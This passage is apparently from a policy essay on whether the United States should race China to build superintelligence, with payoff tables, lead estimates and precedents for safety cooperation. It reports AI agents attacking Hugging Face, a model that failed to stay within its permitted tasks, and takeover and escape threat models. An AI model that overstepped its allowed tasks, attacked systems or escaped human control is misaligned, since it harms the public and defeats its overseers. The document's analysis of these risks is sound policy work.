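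That result depends on mutual restraint being worth far more than winning, and another of their examples shows what happens when the danger is smaller. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if it does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. A government that cares only about national survival would then build, because 10 percent is less than 20. It would hold back only if the danger of losing control were above 20 percent or if it disliked Chinese dominance less. If China also had a 10 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, holding back would be better once dominance seemed less than about 44 percent as bad as extinction.

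### What a race adds to the danger

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as the best humans in every intellectual field. They describe five ways it could lead to catastrophe:

- an AI takes over against its developers' wishes
- someone uses a controlled AI to dominate others
- a country goes to war to stop a rival's program
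- repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses
- people gradually hand power to AI systems that each do as they are told

Solving the technical problem of controlling AI would remove only the danger that an AI takes over against its developers' wishes. A national program could be safe in that sense and still lead to a war or a dictatorship.

They also argue that racing makes safety research less useful. Much of that research measures how dangerous a system is, which helps only if developers can stop when the danger looks too high, and in a race they may feel unable to stop. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. If AI develops twice as fast, they have half as long.

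Winning the race may also benefit a country less than it expects. It might need a large lead to dominate a rival, and such a lead would be hard to keep because AI companies' security is not good enough to stop a determined government from stealing their models. A rival that feared being left behind could also sabotage the leader's data centers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put this argument into a table of payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. They start with the racers' own assumptions, which make the situation a prisoner's dilemma, and then lower the payoffs to account for the dangers of racing and the doubts about the prize. In the resulting table, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

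Even with these reduced payoffs, racing is just as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The case against racing therefore also depends on the claim that a country's choice affects its rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would convince the rival that it has to race too, and that cooperation or threats could persuade it not to. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no rival is. They also note that extinction may be much worse than living under a rival's dominance, which could make holding back the better choice even against such a rival.

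In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between countries. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign, at least in public, that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. But to Beijing, the United States may appear to be trying. In September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Trump was using "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so he may not have been announcing a race to build actual superintelligence, but a Chinese official could hardly rely on that reading.

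Rendall, writing with the same two authors, reduces the case to three dangers for the United States. It might lose the race. It might end up in a war, because governments cannot count AI the way they count missiles, so both sides could believe they would win. Or humans might lose control of AI, in which case neither country wins. The paper quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

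Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on AI safety by itself as well as with other countries. They think researchers might find methods to control superintelligence, and that other countries would probably adopt those methods.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Casar's image of a car heading for a cliff fits the strong form, since it makes no difference who is driving when the car goes over. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used a similar image in 2017, when he compared ignoring the danger to driving toward a cliff and hoping to run out of gas first. Casar's partner in the Senate, Bernie Sanders of Vermont, also uses it, saying "you don’t just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes" in a statement carried by Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

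Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Its sponsors want Democrats to make it a priority if they win back Congress in November, Common Dreams reported. Guthrie, who chairs the House committee on energy and commerce, said at an event where Casar also spoke that even a bipartisan AI bill might not come until 2027, according to MeriTalk.

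*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, does not mention China by name. It says American policy would be to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, work with allies, and measures such as export controls. The pause would end when the new department had its rules in place, and the summary does not make it depend on what China does. Casar says American limits would show Beijing that the United States is serious about the verifiable treaty he wants. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the odds, most of the bill's value depends on whether that works.

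The bill defines superintelligence mainly by its capabilities. According to the bill's summary, the term covers AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, and AI capable of disempowering humanity. The ban would therefore apply even to a system that its developers could control. Casar does not seem to think that losing control is the only problem. He warned about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI," and if the wrong humans could wield it, then it matters who builds it.

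The bill's supporters in the industry also differ on how likely disaster is. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Cerón Uribe's argument for a ban requires only a serious risk of disaster.

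### How certain would disaster have to be?

Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that any superintelligence escapes and kills everyone. In the other 5 percent of cases, somebody controls it, and who that is may matter a great deal. "It does not matter who builds it" is strictly true only if failure is certain, or if all the possible winners would be equally good. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allow for a small chance of avoiding failure when they write that AI researchers have "almost no chance of success."

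The reply is that a 5 percent chance of a good outcome is too little to justify making the danger worse. If racing raised the danger from 95 to 97.5 percent, it would halve that chance. For someone who sees no value in a rival's success, racing would then have to double the country's chance of winning just to offset this loss. The same increase matters much less when the danger is low, since going from 20 to 22.5 percent reduces the chance of a good outcome by only about 3 percent, from 80 to 77.5 percent.

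Besides building a superintelligence or watching a rival build one, a country can try to get everyone to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *If Anyone Builds It* that this might not even be very hard. How likely would success have to be to make trying worthwhile?

Assume that a country that races is certain to win, and that a country that holds back is certain to lose unless everyone stops. Extinction is worth 0. Our own controlled superintelligence is worth 1, and so is a world where nobody builds one. As before, W is the value of a rival's controlled superintelligence. Holding back is better if the chance that everyone stops is higher than this:

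| Chance that a superintelligence escapes | If W = 0 | If W = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 80% | 67% |

If the risk of extinction is 95 percent even when a country's own program wins, then even someone who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction should give up certain victory for a better than 5 percent chance of stopping everyone. The objection is right that it still matters who wins, but this makes little difference to what a country should do.

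The assumption of certain victory favors racing, but the table also assumes that a world without superintelligence is as good as one where we control it, which favors holding back. Someone who thought a world without superintelligence was only half as good, and put W at 0, would need twice the chance of stopping everyone shown in the first column to justify holding back. If the danger is 95 percent, the required chance is still only 10 percent, but if the danger is below 50 percent, no chance would be high enough.

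Strict indifference to who builds superintelligence is therefore very hard to defend, but the weaker form can still be defended if the danger is high and there is a realistic chance of stopping everyone. If the danger is nearer 20 percent, the risk of losing control is enough by itself to rule out racing only if a general halt is likely. Otherwise, the case against racing depends much more on whether a race would also bring war or dictatorship, and on how bad it would be for the rival to win.

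## The view that who builds it first still matters

A country that doubts it can get everyone to stop building superintelligence may still care a great deal about building it first. One reason is safety, because a country far ahead can take time to check its work, while one with a rival close behind may feel that it cannot. The other reason is power, because whoever controls a superintelligence might be able to dominate everyone else. The two reasons are separate, since a long lead would help with safety even if the rival had no wish to dominate anyone, and a hostile rival would be a threat even if AI were easy to control.

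### A lead as time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the safety argument its best-known form in 2024, in an essay series called Situational Awareness. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and then improve very quickly. He thought that during that process developers might have to stop for six months to make sure they could trust their systems, or shift much of their computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. If America were two years ahead, it could stop for six months and still be a year and a half ahead, but if it were only two months ahead, it would end up four months behind, so Aschenbrenner expected it to race on without any margin for safety.

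Aschenbrenner also wanted America to use the rest of its lead to negotiate with China. Once it was clear that America would win, Washington would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He thought any treaty signed before then would collapse, because a country that secretly broke it for a few months might gain a decisive advantage.

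Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Aschenbrenner worried about theft, which he thought could let China catch up immediately. Chinese developers were still behind in late 2026, so anything they had stolen by then had not been enough for them to catch up.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, makes a similar case. In a close race, Anthropic argues, companies would feel pressure to release new models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The paper describes an American lead of 12 to 24 months as a possibility for 2028. Anthropic thinks it "may be possible to lock in" such a lead if the United States stops chip smuggling, closes off Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centers, and prevents distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from another developer's model. In May, Anthropic put the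 existing lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. Anthropic proposes policies for gaining and keeping a lead but doesn't specify how much of it anyone should give up for safety. It would also profit from several of these policies, since they would hold back its competitors.

By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had decided that companies needed to start giving some of it up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet. He thinks an extra year or two to make AI safer before it reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. Under his proposal,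 companies would continue to train new models, but outside evaluators would work inside each company, and companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wants to get this extra time without giving up the American lead. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because China could overtake them if they slowed by more. He therefore also wants to widen the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his proposals include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against theft and distillation.

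*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, objects that Amodei is asking America to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. America can do both if China slows down more than America does. But a six-month lead would let America slow down by only six months, well short of an extra year or two. To get that much time, America would need the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, or it would need China to slow down when it does.

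Nobody has measured how much a longer lead would improve safety. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that the chance of AI taking over would still be about 20 percent if Anthropic were three months ahead of its competitors. His overall estimate, which doesn't assume a careful company is ahead, is about 40 percent. He thinks the danger would be substantially lower if the company had a lead of two or three years and used it well for safety, but he gives no number and doesn't expect this to happen. These are one person's guesses about a company's lead over other companies, most of them American, so they support Aschenbrenner's argument about countries only indirectly.

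### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates of the American lead differ partly because they compare different things. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six or seven months behind American ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei, in a second essay from November 2026, wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Both estimates compare model quality, as does the six-month estimate that Senator Cruz attributed to technology leaders.

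The gap in computing power is wider. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that America has about ten times as much as China, which he considers worth one to two years. Anthropic cites an analysis of chipmakers' plans, under which China's Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures suggest how far ahead America might be if each country had to rely on its own resources.

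Chinese AI developers benefit from following American companies. They can distill American models, copy methods that those companies have already shown to work, read published research, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind, about seven months further than they are now.

If that is right, an American slowdown would slow China too. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting the computing power that American companies use, or how much AI research they hand over to AI, would shrink their lead, though ChinaTalk thinks it probably wouldn't eliminate it. This supports Casar's claim that an American pause would slow China. Cruz and Guthrie overlook this effect when they assume that China would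 carry on as before. But the effect would end once China caught up, because China would then have no more advanced American models to learn from and would advance at whatever speed it could manage alone.

The safety laws Alexander considers mainly require large companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their AI could help cause mass casualties. He estimates that the testing would cost about $25 million, compared with $25 to $75 billion for training a single leading model. People at AI companies told him that delays and paperwork would bring the total to perhaps 1 percent of training costs. He adds another 1 percent for the rules campaigners are likely to ask for next, such as outside audits. Together, these costs would reduce America's advantage in computing power from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

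Each step forward in AI takes several times as much computing power as the last, so small changes in the ratio cost little time. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, the costs are roughly these:

| Policy | American advantage in computing power | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2 percent to training costs | 10 times to 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Giving up half of America's computing power | 10 times to 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
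| Selling China enough advanced chips to cut the advantage to 2 times | 10 times to 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The last row reflects a forecast Alexander cites of what would happen if the United States allowed direct chip sales. He points out that some people who warn that safety rules would make the country lose the race also support selling the chips. Representative Mast thought even six days could matter, and the rules in the first row would cause about that much delay.

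But those rules are much milder than what Amodei wants. In November he asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model to help build the next one, Freedom Bunker reported. The resulting delay would be shorter than the wait itself, because researchers could keep working with older models, but it could easily be more than a few days. Alexander's calculation shows that a country can spare the time for safety testing, but not that it can spare enough to slow down for a year.

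### Do companies spend their lead on safety?

Lead time makes AI safer only if somebody uses it to improve safety. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that developers without a lead will not stop, even those known for caution.

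OpenAI paused training or held back a release several times in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, according to the Associated Press. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. These decisions show that a company in a close race will sometimes accept delays. But OpenAI acted after an incident or a bad test result, and waiting for a failure may leave a company too late to act if the first serious one involves a superintelligence.

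Anthropic's most recent delay was more like what Aschenbrenner had in mind. In November it put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if Anthropic was not satisfied by then. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. It barred new frontier models from helping with research on their successors for 14 days, except for safety work.

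Amodei also claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The blogger thezvi agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not, and that sometimes it had little choice. He also thinks that by racing toward superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic encourages others to race.

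Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Freedom Bunker reported. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Such close competition is a serious problem for the safety argument. America may be six months ahead of China, but no American company has that kind of lead over all the others, so one that slows down alone is likely to lose customers to another American company long before China catches up. America could use its lead to slow down only if all the leading companies did so together. They would probably need the government's help, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles.

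The politicians who could arrange this mostly want to protect the American lead. In September House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushing AI rules into law would make the United States lose the AI race to China, CBS News reported, and Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy." So far, companies have given up weeks of their lead to work on safety, while the country as a whole has deliberately given up almost none.

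A large lead could also provoke the rival. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AI as capable as humans, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. He writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window." Katzke and Futerman share this fear. If they are right, a two-year lead would allow less than two years of safe development, and China would have more reason to act as the lead grew.

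### What a rival could do with a controlled AI

The argument from power depends on whether a superintelligence that stays under its owner's control would give that owner a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014 to mean enough power for "complete world domination," which is much more than having the strongest army.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would give the country that builds it first a decisive military advantage. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition fought Iraq, then the world's fourth-largest army. The two sides had similar numbers of troops and tanks, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent researchers to compress a century of military progress into less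 than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI could become a lead of decades in military technology. He believes such a lead would be enough to disarm even a nuclear power, though Fearon doubts this.

In an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz breaks the case for racing into four claims that its supporters usually run together:

1. An AI that confers a decisive strategic advantage is possible.
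2. It would be good for the United States to have it first.
3. The United States could build it soon enough to justify the effort.
4. Trying to build it would still be America's best choice once other countries had reacted.

Mateusz doubts claim 3 in particular. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but it could not impose the governments it wanted without greater sacrifices than it was willing to make. Iraq offers evidence for both sides of this dispute. The United States used its technology to destroy Iraq's army within days in 1991, but in the later war that technology did not give it control of the country's politics.

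This objection weakens hopes for an American victory more than fears of a Chinese one. A government that wanted to use a superintelligence to spread democracy would need willing partners, but one that only wanted to destroy another country's armed forces, or frighten it into giving in, would not. The objection also does not reduce the danger of escape. Mateusz notes that an AI could be capable of wrecking civilization and still be unable to put one country reliably in charge of the others. Racing to build such an AI would create the danger without securing that control.

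Bauschard asks what the rival would be leading in. To build and use drones, a country needs minerals, factories, trained engineers and a way to move equipment to the front, as well as a good model. America might have the better models while China had the better robots, and an advantage would matter only if it changed what one side could do to the other. According to Astral Codex Ten, China accepts a lag of a year or two in models and tries to put AI to use in industry and weapons sooner. If that works, the country with the best models might not have the most military power. The two reasons for wanting to be first, safety and power, therefore call for different kinds of lead. Safety depends on how soon the rival will have an AI that would be dangerous if it escaped, while power also depends on how quickly each side can turn AI into weapons.

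Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but treating it as obedient to its government when he writes about China. Yet in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says both that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI and that, if they avoided this, China could dominate democracies militarily. A government that does not know which of the two will happen has reason to worry about both, since a 20 percent chance of escape, for example, still leaves an 80 percent chance that the AI stays under control.

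### Senator Cruz's argument

According to El Destape, Cruz feared that a shutdown would let China close the six-month gap and then take a big lead, leaving America without the tools to defend itself. He also said that China sets no safety limits on its AI. He still wanted a balance, so he was not rejecting every safety measure.

If China sets no limits, its AI is probably more dangerous than America's, which would contradict premise 2 of the original argument. His prediction of a big Chinese lead assumes that China could keep up its speed without American models to follow, but ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that assumption is at least partly wrong.

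Cruz's argument depends mostly on the claim about defense. Like the remark about killer robots, this claim could refer to an escaped AI or to the Chinese government. If Cruz means an escaped AI, he is assuming that a controlled AI could defeat it. If he means the Chinese government, he is assuming that a fairly short lead would give China something close to a decisive strategic advantage.

A country also may not need a lead to defend itself. Bauschard agrees with Cruz that America cannot stop developing AI while China continues, but he wants America to keep enough military and economic strength to deter an attack. He thinks America should keep pace with China and could safely slow down whenever China did. Cruz's conclusion that America must stay ahead follows only if matching China is not safe enough, perhaps because whoever crosses some threshold first wins permanently.

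### Defeat compared with extinction

The choice between racing and slowing down also depends on how bad defeat would be. During the Cold War, some Western anticommunists said "Better dead than Red." If that applies to all of humanity, then W, the value of a rival's controlled superintelligence, is at most 0, the value of extinction, and there is nothing to lose by risking extinction to avoid defeat. The slogan is easier to defend as a choice about one's own life. A government that races toward superintelligence is also choosing for people in Brazil and India, who might prefer Chinese dominance to death.

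The American physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of an earlier danger. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton, a leader of the bomb project. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. He wrote this 14 years later, so it is better evidence of what he believed in 1956 than of what anyone said in 1942. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him, reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, later insisted that igniting the atmosphere had never been possible.

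If Buck's number is right, it implies an extreme view of defeat. Suppose giving up the bomb would have raised Germany's chance of winning the war by ten percentage points. Someone who would still give it up to avoid a three-in-a-million risk of extinction must think defeat only about 0.003 percent as bad as extinction. That may seem absurd, but less so to someone who counts everyone who would never be born, because tyrannies have always ended and people who survive one can rebuild.

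Aschenbrenner would reply that a tyranny with superintelligence might never end. Past dictators relied on soldiers and police who could refuse to shoot, and they had to fear coups. An army of obedient robots would remove both limits, and AI could watch every citizen for signs of dissent. If such a regime lasted as long as humanity did, Compton's comparison would be much weaker. Permanent tyranny might still be better than extinction, since people would be alive and many might live well, but W would be far lower than for an ordinary defeat.

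### How much worse would a Chinese victory be?

American officials often speak as if it were obvious that who builds it first matters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter," according to The New Indian Express. Anthropic points out that the Chinese government already uses AI to censor speech and to watch ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, and that its exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere. Anthropic also argues that authoritarian governments have until now needed large numbers of people to carry out repression, and that powerful AI could do the work instead.

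But Katzke and Futerman's warning about concentrated power applies here too, since a controlled superintelligence could do the same for an American president who wanted to stay in office. People who want America to win recognize this danger. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, names loss of control and the concentration of power in one person or company as the two main risks of AI. Amodei has argued that democracies should use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The dangers he lists include swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and personalized propaganda, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

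In the earlier example, we assumed that our own success would be entirely good, and slowing down was better once W exceeded about 0.77. If success might instead end in a dictatorship at home as bad as a rival's victory, the chance of dictatorship would have to be about 70 percent before slowing down became better for someone who puts W at 0.5. At a W of 0.7, a chance of about 29 percent would be enough.

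The risk of concentrated power at home is therefore a strong argument for people who were already close to undecided, and a weaker one for people who think a Chinese victory would be terrible. It becomes stronger if racing makes dictatorship more likely, as Katzke and Futerman believe, because a government that slowed down would have more time to set limits on its own use of AI. Someone who trusts American institutions to survive a superintelligence will find the argument mostly unconvincing, but they would also have to trust every future president, since the system would still be there after an election.

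Chinese leaders can make the same calculation about an American victory. The worse they expect it to be, the more risk they will accept to prevent it. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference would make defeat easier for Beijing to accept, so Beijing might be less willing to take desperate risks. But nobody could hold a country with a decisive strategic advantage to that promise.

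## The view that the rival's program must be made safe or stopped

A country that made its own AI program perfectly safe would still face the whole danger from its rival's. In the earlier example, the total danger was 24 percent after our extra safety work, and it would still be 20 percent if our program were perfectly safe. Cutting the rival's chance of losing control to 5 percent, to match ours, would reduce the total to a little under 10 percent, and stopping the rival's program would reduce it to 5 percent. These figures assume that the two programs fail independently and that a controlled AI can't protect anyone from an uncontrolled one.

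Some people therefore conclude that safety efforts have to reach the rival's program. A country might help its rival build AI safely, or it might stop the rival's program, either through an agreement that binds both countries or by threatening to wreck whatever the rival builds.

### What rivals can safely share

Helping a rival make its AI safer is awkward because the same knowledge often makes AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. The model becomes more likely to do what people ask, which also makes it a better product. A government that gave its rival an improved version of this technique would strengthen the rival's industry.

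Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, propose four questions to ask about any joint project. Would it advance dangerous capabilities everywhere? Would it help the rival catch up? Would it reveal other national secrets? And would it give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software? They put these questions to four areas of research:

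| Area | Example | Main danger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data center's hardware and security | Easier |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Countries bend the standards to suit themselves | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computer cluster for safety research | Either side uses it to build more capable AI | Harder |
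| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Test methods improve the rival's models or expose secrets | Harder |

Bucknall and colleagues rate the areas only relative to one another, and they do not want governments to avoid the harder ones. Some evaluations are much riskier to share than others. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to draw out its full abilities, and the techniques they use may work just as well in a product. Telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and the standing instructions of some newer models now include that phrase. But two rivals could compare tests for false or biased answers without revealing much.

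The two easier areas, verification and protocols, would do little directly to keep a superintelligence under control. Verification shows whether a country is keeping a promise, and protocols are safe to share because they mostly contain what both sides already know. Systems that monitor an AI at work are closer to what a rival would need, and Bucknall and colleagues think countries could test these together with less risk than testing the models themselves. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, there is no method to share yet, and cooperation would mean looking for one together.

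Chinese and American researchers already collaborate on some AI safety work. According to Bucknall and colleagues, researchers in China have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, although most American safety research has no foreign co-authors. Chinese developers can also read published papers. Governments therefore mainly have to decide whether to share unpublished work and information about failures that companies would prefer to keep quiet.

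Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du discuss those failures in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). A company that reports an accident helps everyone else avoid it, but reporting hurts the company and may show attackers where it is weak. They argue that the United States has an interest in safety cooperation even if it never trusts China, shares its best models or slows down, because both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and third countries. The talks that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 could easily achieve that modest aim, but reporting accidents would help with superintelligence only if the first serious failures were survivable.

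The table shows how high a rival's chance of being first could go before sharing our safety work stopped being worthwhile. It assumes that we have slowed down to do that work, so that before any sharing each side has an even chance of being first. Sharing would cut the rival's chance of losing control from 20 to 5 percent, but it would also make the rival more likely to be first. As before, W is the value of a rival's controlled superintelligence.

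| W | If a controlled AI gives perfect protection from a later one | If it gives none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 74% |
| 0.77 | 76% | 100% |

If whoever builds the AI first can protect everyone from later AIs, someone who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction should share nothing that speeds up the rival. If no such protection is possible, even that person should accept speeding up the rival somewhat, since the rival's AI could kill them whether it came first or second.

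### Launch locks and Soviet reactors

The United States has helped a rival with safety before. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered the military to fit locks, called permissive action links, to American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could set one off without a code. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

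The Soviet Union later put locks on its own weapons. But Soviet leaders had always wanted tight control over them, so it is hard to say how much the American designs contributed. Sharing also became harder as the technology advanced. When China asked for help with similar locks in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared that explaining them would reveal too much about American warheads.

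A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but a method for controlling AI may change how well the whole system works. Locks also only had to stop people from using a weapon without permission, whereas AI controls may have to stop the AI itself from getting around them.

The other precedent began on April 26, 1986, when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across Europe. Soviet engineers added neutron-absorbing material to their other reactors of the same type and made emergency shutdown faster. In 1989 plant operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends experts to inspect one another's plants. In July 1992 the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, agreed in Munich on a program to make Soviet-designed reactors safer. The European Union alone set aside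 about €1.3 billion for nuclear safety in the former Soviet republics between 1991 and 2006.

The results were good but incomplete. Ukraine shut Chernobyl's last working reactor in December 2000, after a deal with the G7. Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia closed their riskiest reactors as a condition of joining the European Union. Russia accepted the help but still runs several Chernobyl-type reactors, with safety improvements, long after Western governments had hoped they would close. None of these reactors has had another accident like Chernobyl, partly because of the Soviet Union's own modifications.

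The case is encouraging because the helpers were protecting themselves from fallout, much as a country that helped its rival would be protecting itself from an escaped AI. But most of the money arrived after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when the recipients needed it badly and nobody saw their power stations as a military threat. Western engineers also knew how to run a reactor safely. And the cooperation followed a disaster that Europe survived, whereas a country that waits for a similar accident with a superintelligence may be too late to help.

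### How help can backfire

Making a dangerous machine safer may also give its owner a reason to keep using it, as Russia's reactors suggest. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study this effect in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes their model as a mix of a nuclear arms race, where seeking power endangers both sides, and a patent race, where the first to finish gets the reward.

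Two states compete to deploy a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each may learn more about it over time. Until one of them fully masters it, a state that understands the technology reasonably well has three choices. It can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely both to win the race and to cause the disaster. A state with less knowledge can only wait or deploy its most powerful version.

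*Safety Not Guaranteed* gives an example in which one state is ahead and the two states are not especially hostile (enmity is 0.3, so W is 0.7).

- If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster, both states can afford to wait at first. If the one behind catches up, they deploy the weaker version.
- If the chance is below about 17 percent, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

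Suppose researchers cut the danger of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 percent. Each deployment would be safer, but both states would rush to deploy, so a disaster would be more likely overall. Economists call this risk compensation.

The effect depends on the states having held back out of fear. If a state is already deploying its most dangerous technology, as is more often the case when enmity is high, making that technology safer helps. A large enough safety improvement also makes up for the extra recklessness. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states will choose it instead.

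If Senator Cruz is right that China sets no safety limits on its AI, American safety methods could hardly make China more reckless, so the case for sharing them is stronger. Sharing is riskier if Chinese leaders have so far stayed out of a race to superintelligence because they fear it. That is a real possibility, since Rendall and colleagues saw no clear sign of China racing. An unfinished control method might then reassure Beijing enough to start racing, even though the method doesn't work.

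The same model gives a reason to worry less about helping a rival catch up. When enmity is high and the state behind is capable enough to have some chance of winning, it gambles on technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it becomes more careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that human participants who were behind were also more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

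But a state that is hopelessly behind gives up, so the danger could also fall if the leader pulled further ahead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn against using their results to justify helping either side. In their model, reducing enmity never raises the lowest risk the two states can achieve, so it is a safer aim than any particular gap between them.

### Stopping everyone by agreement

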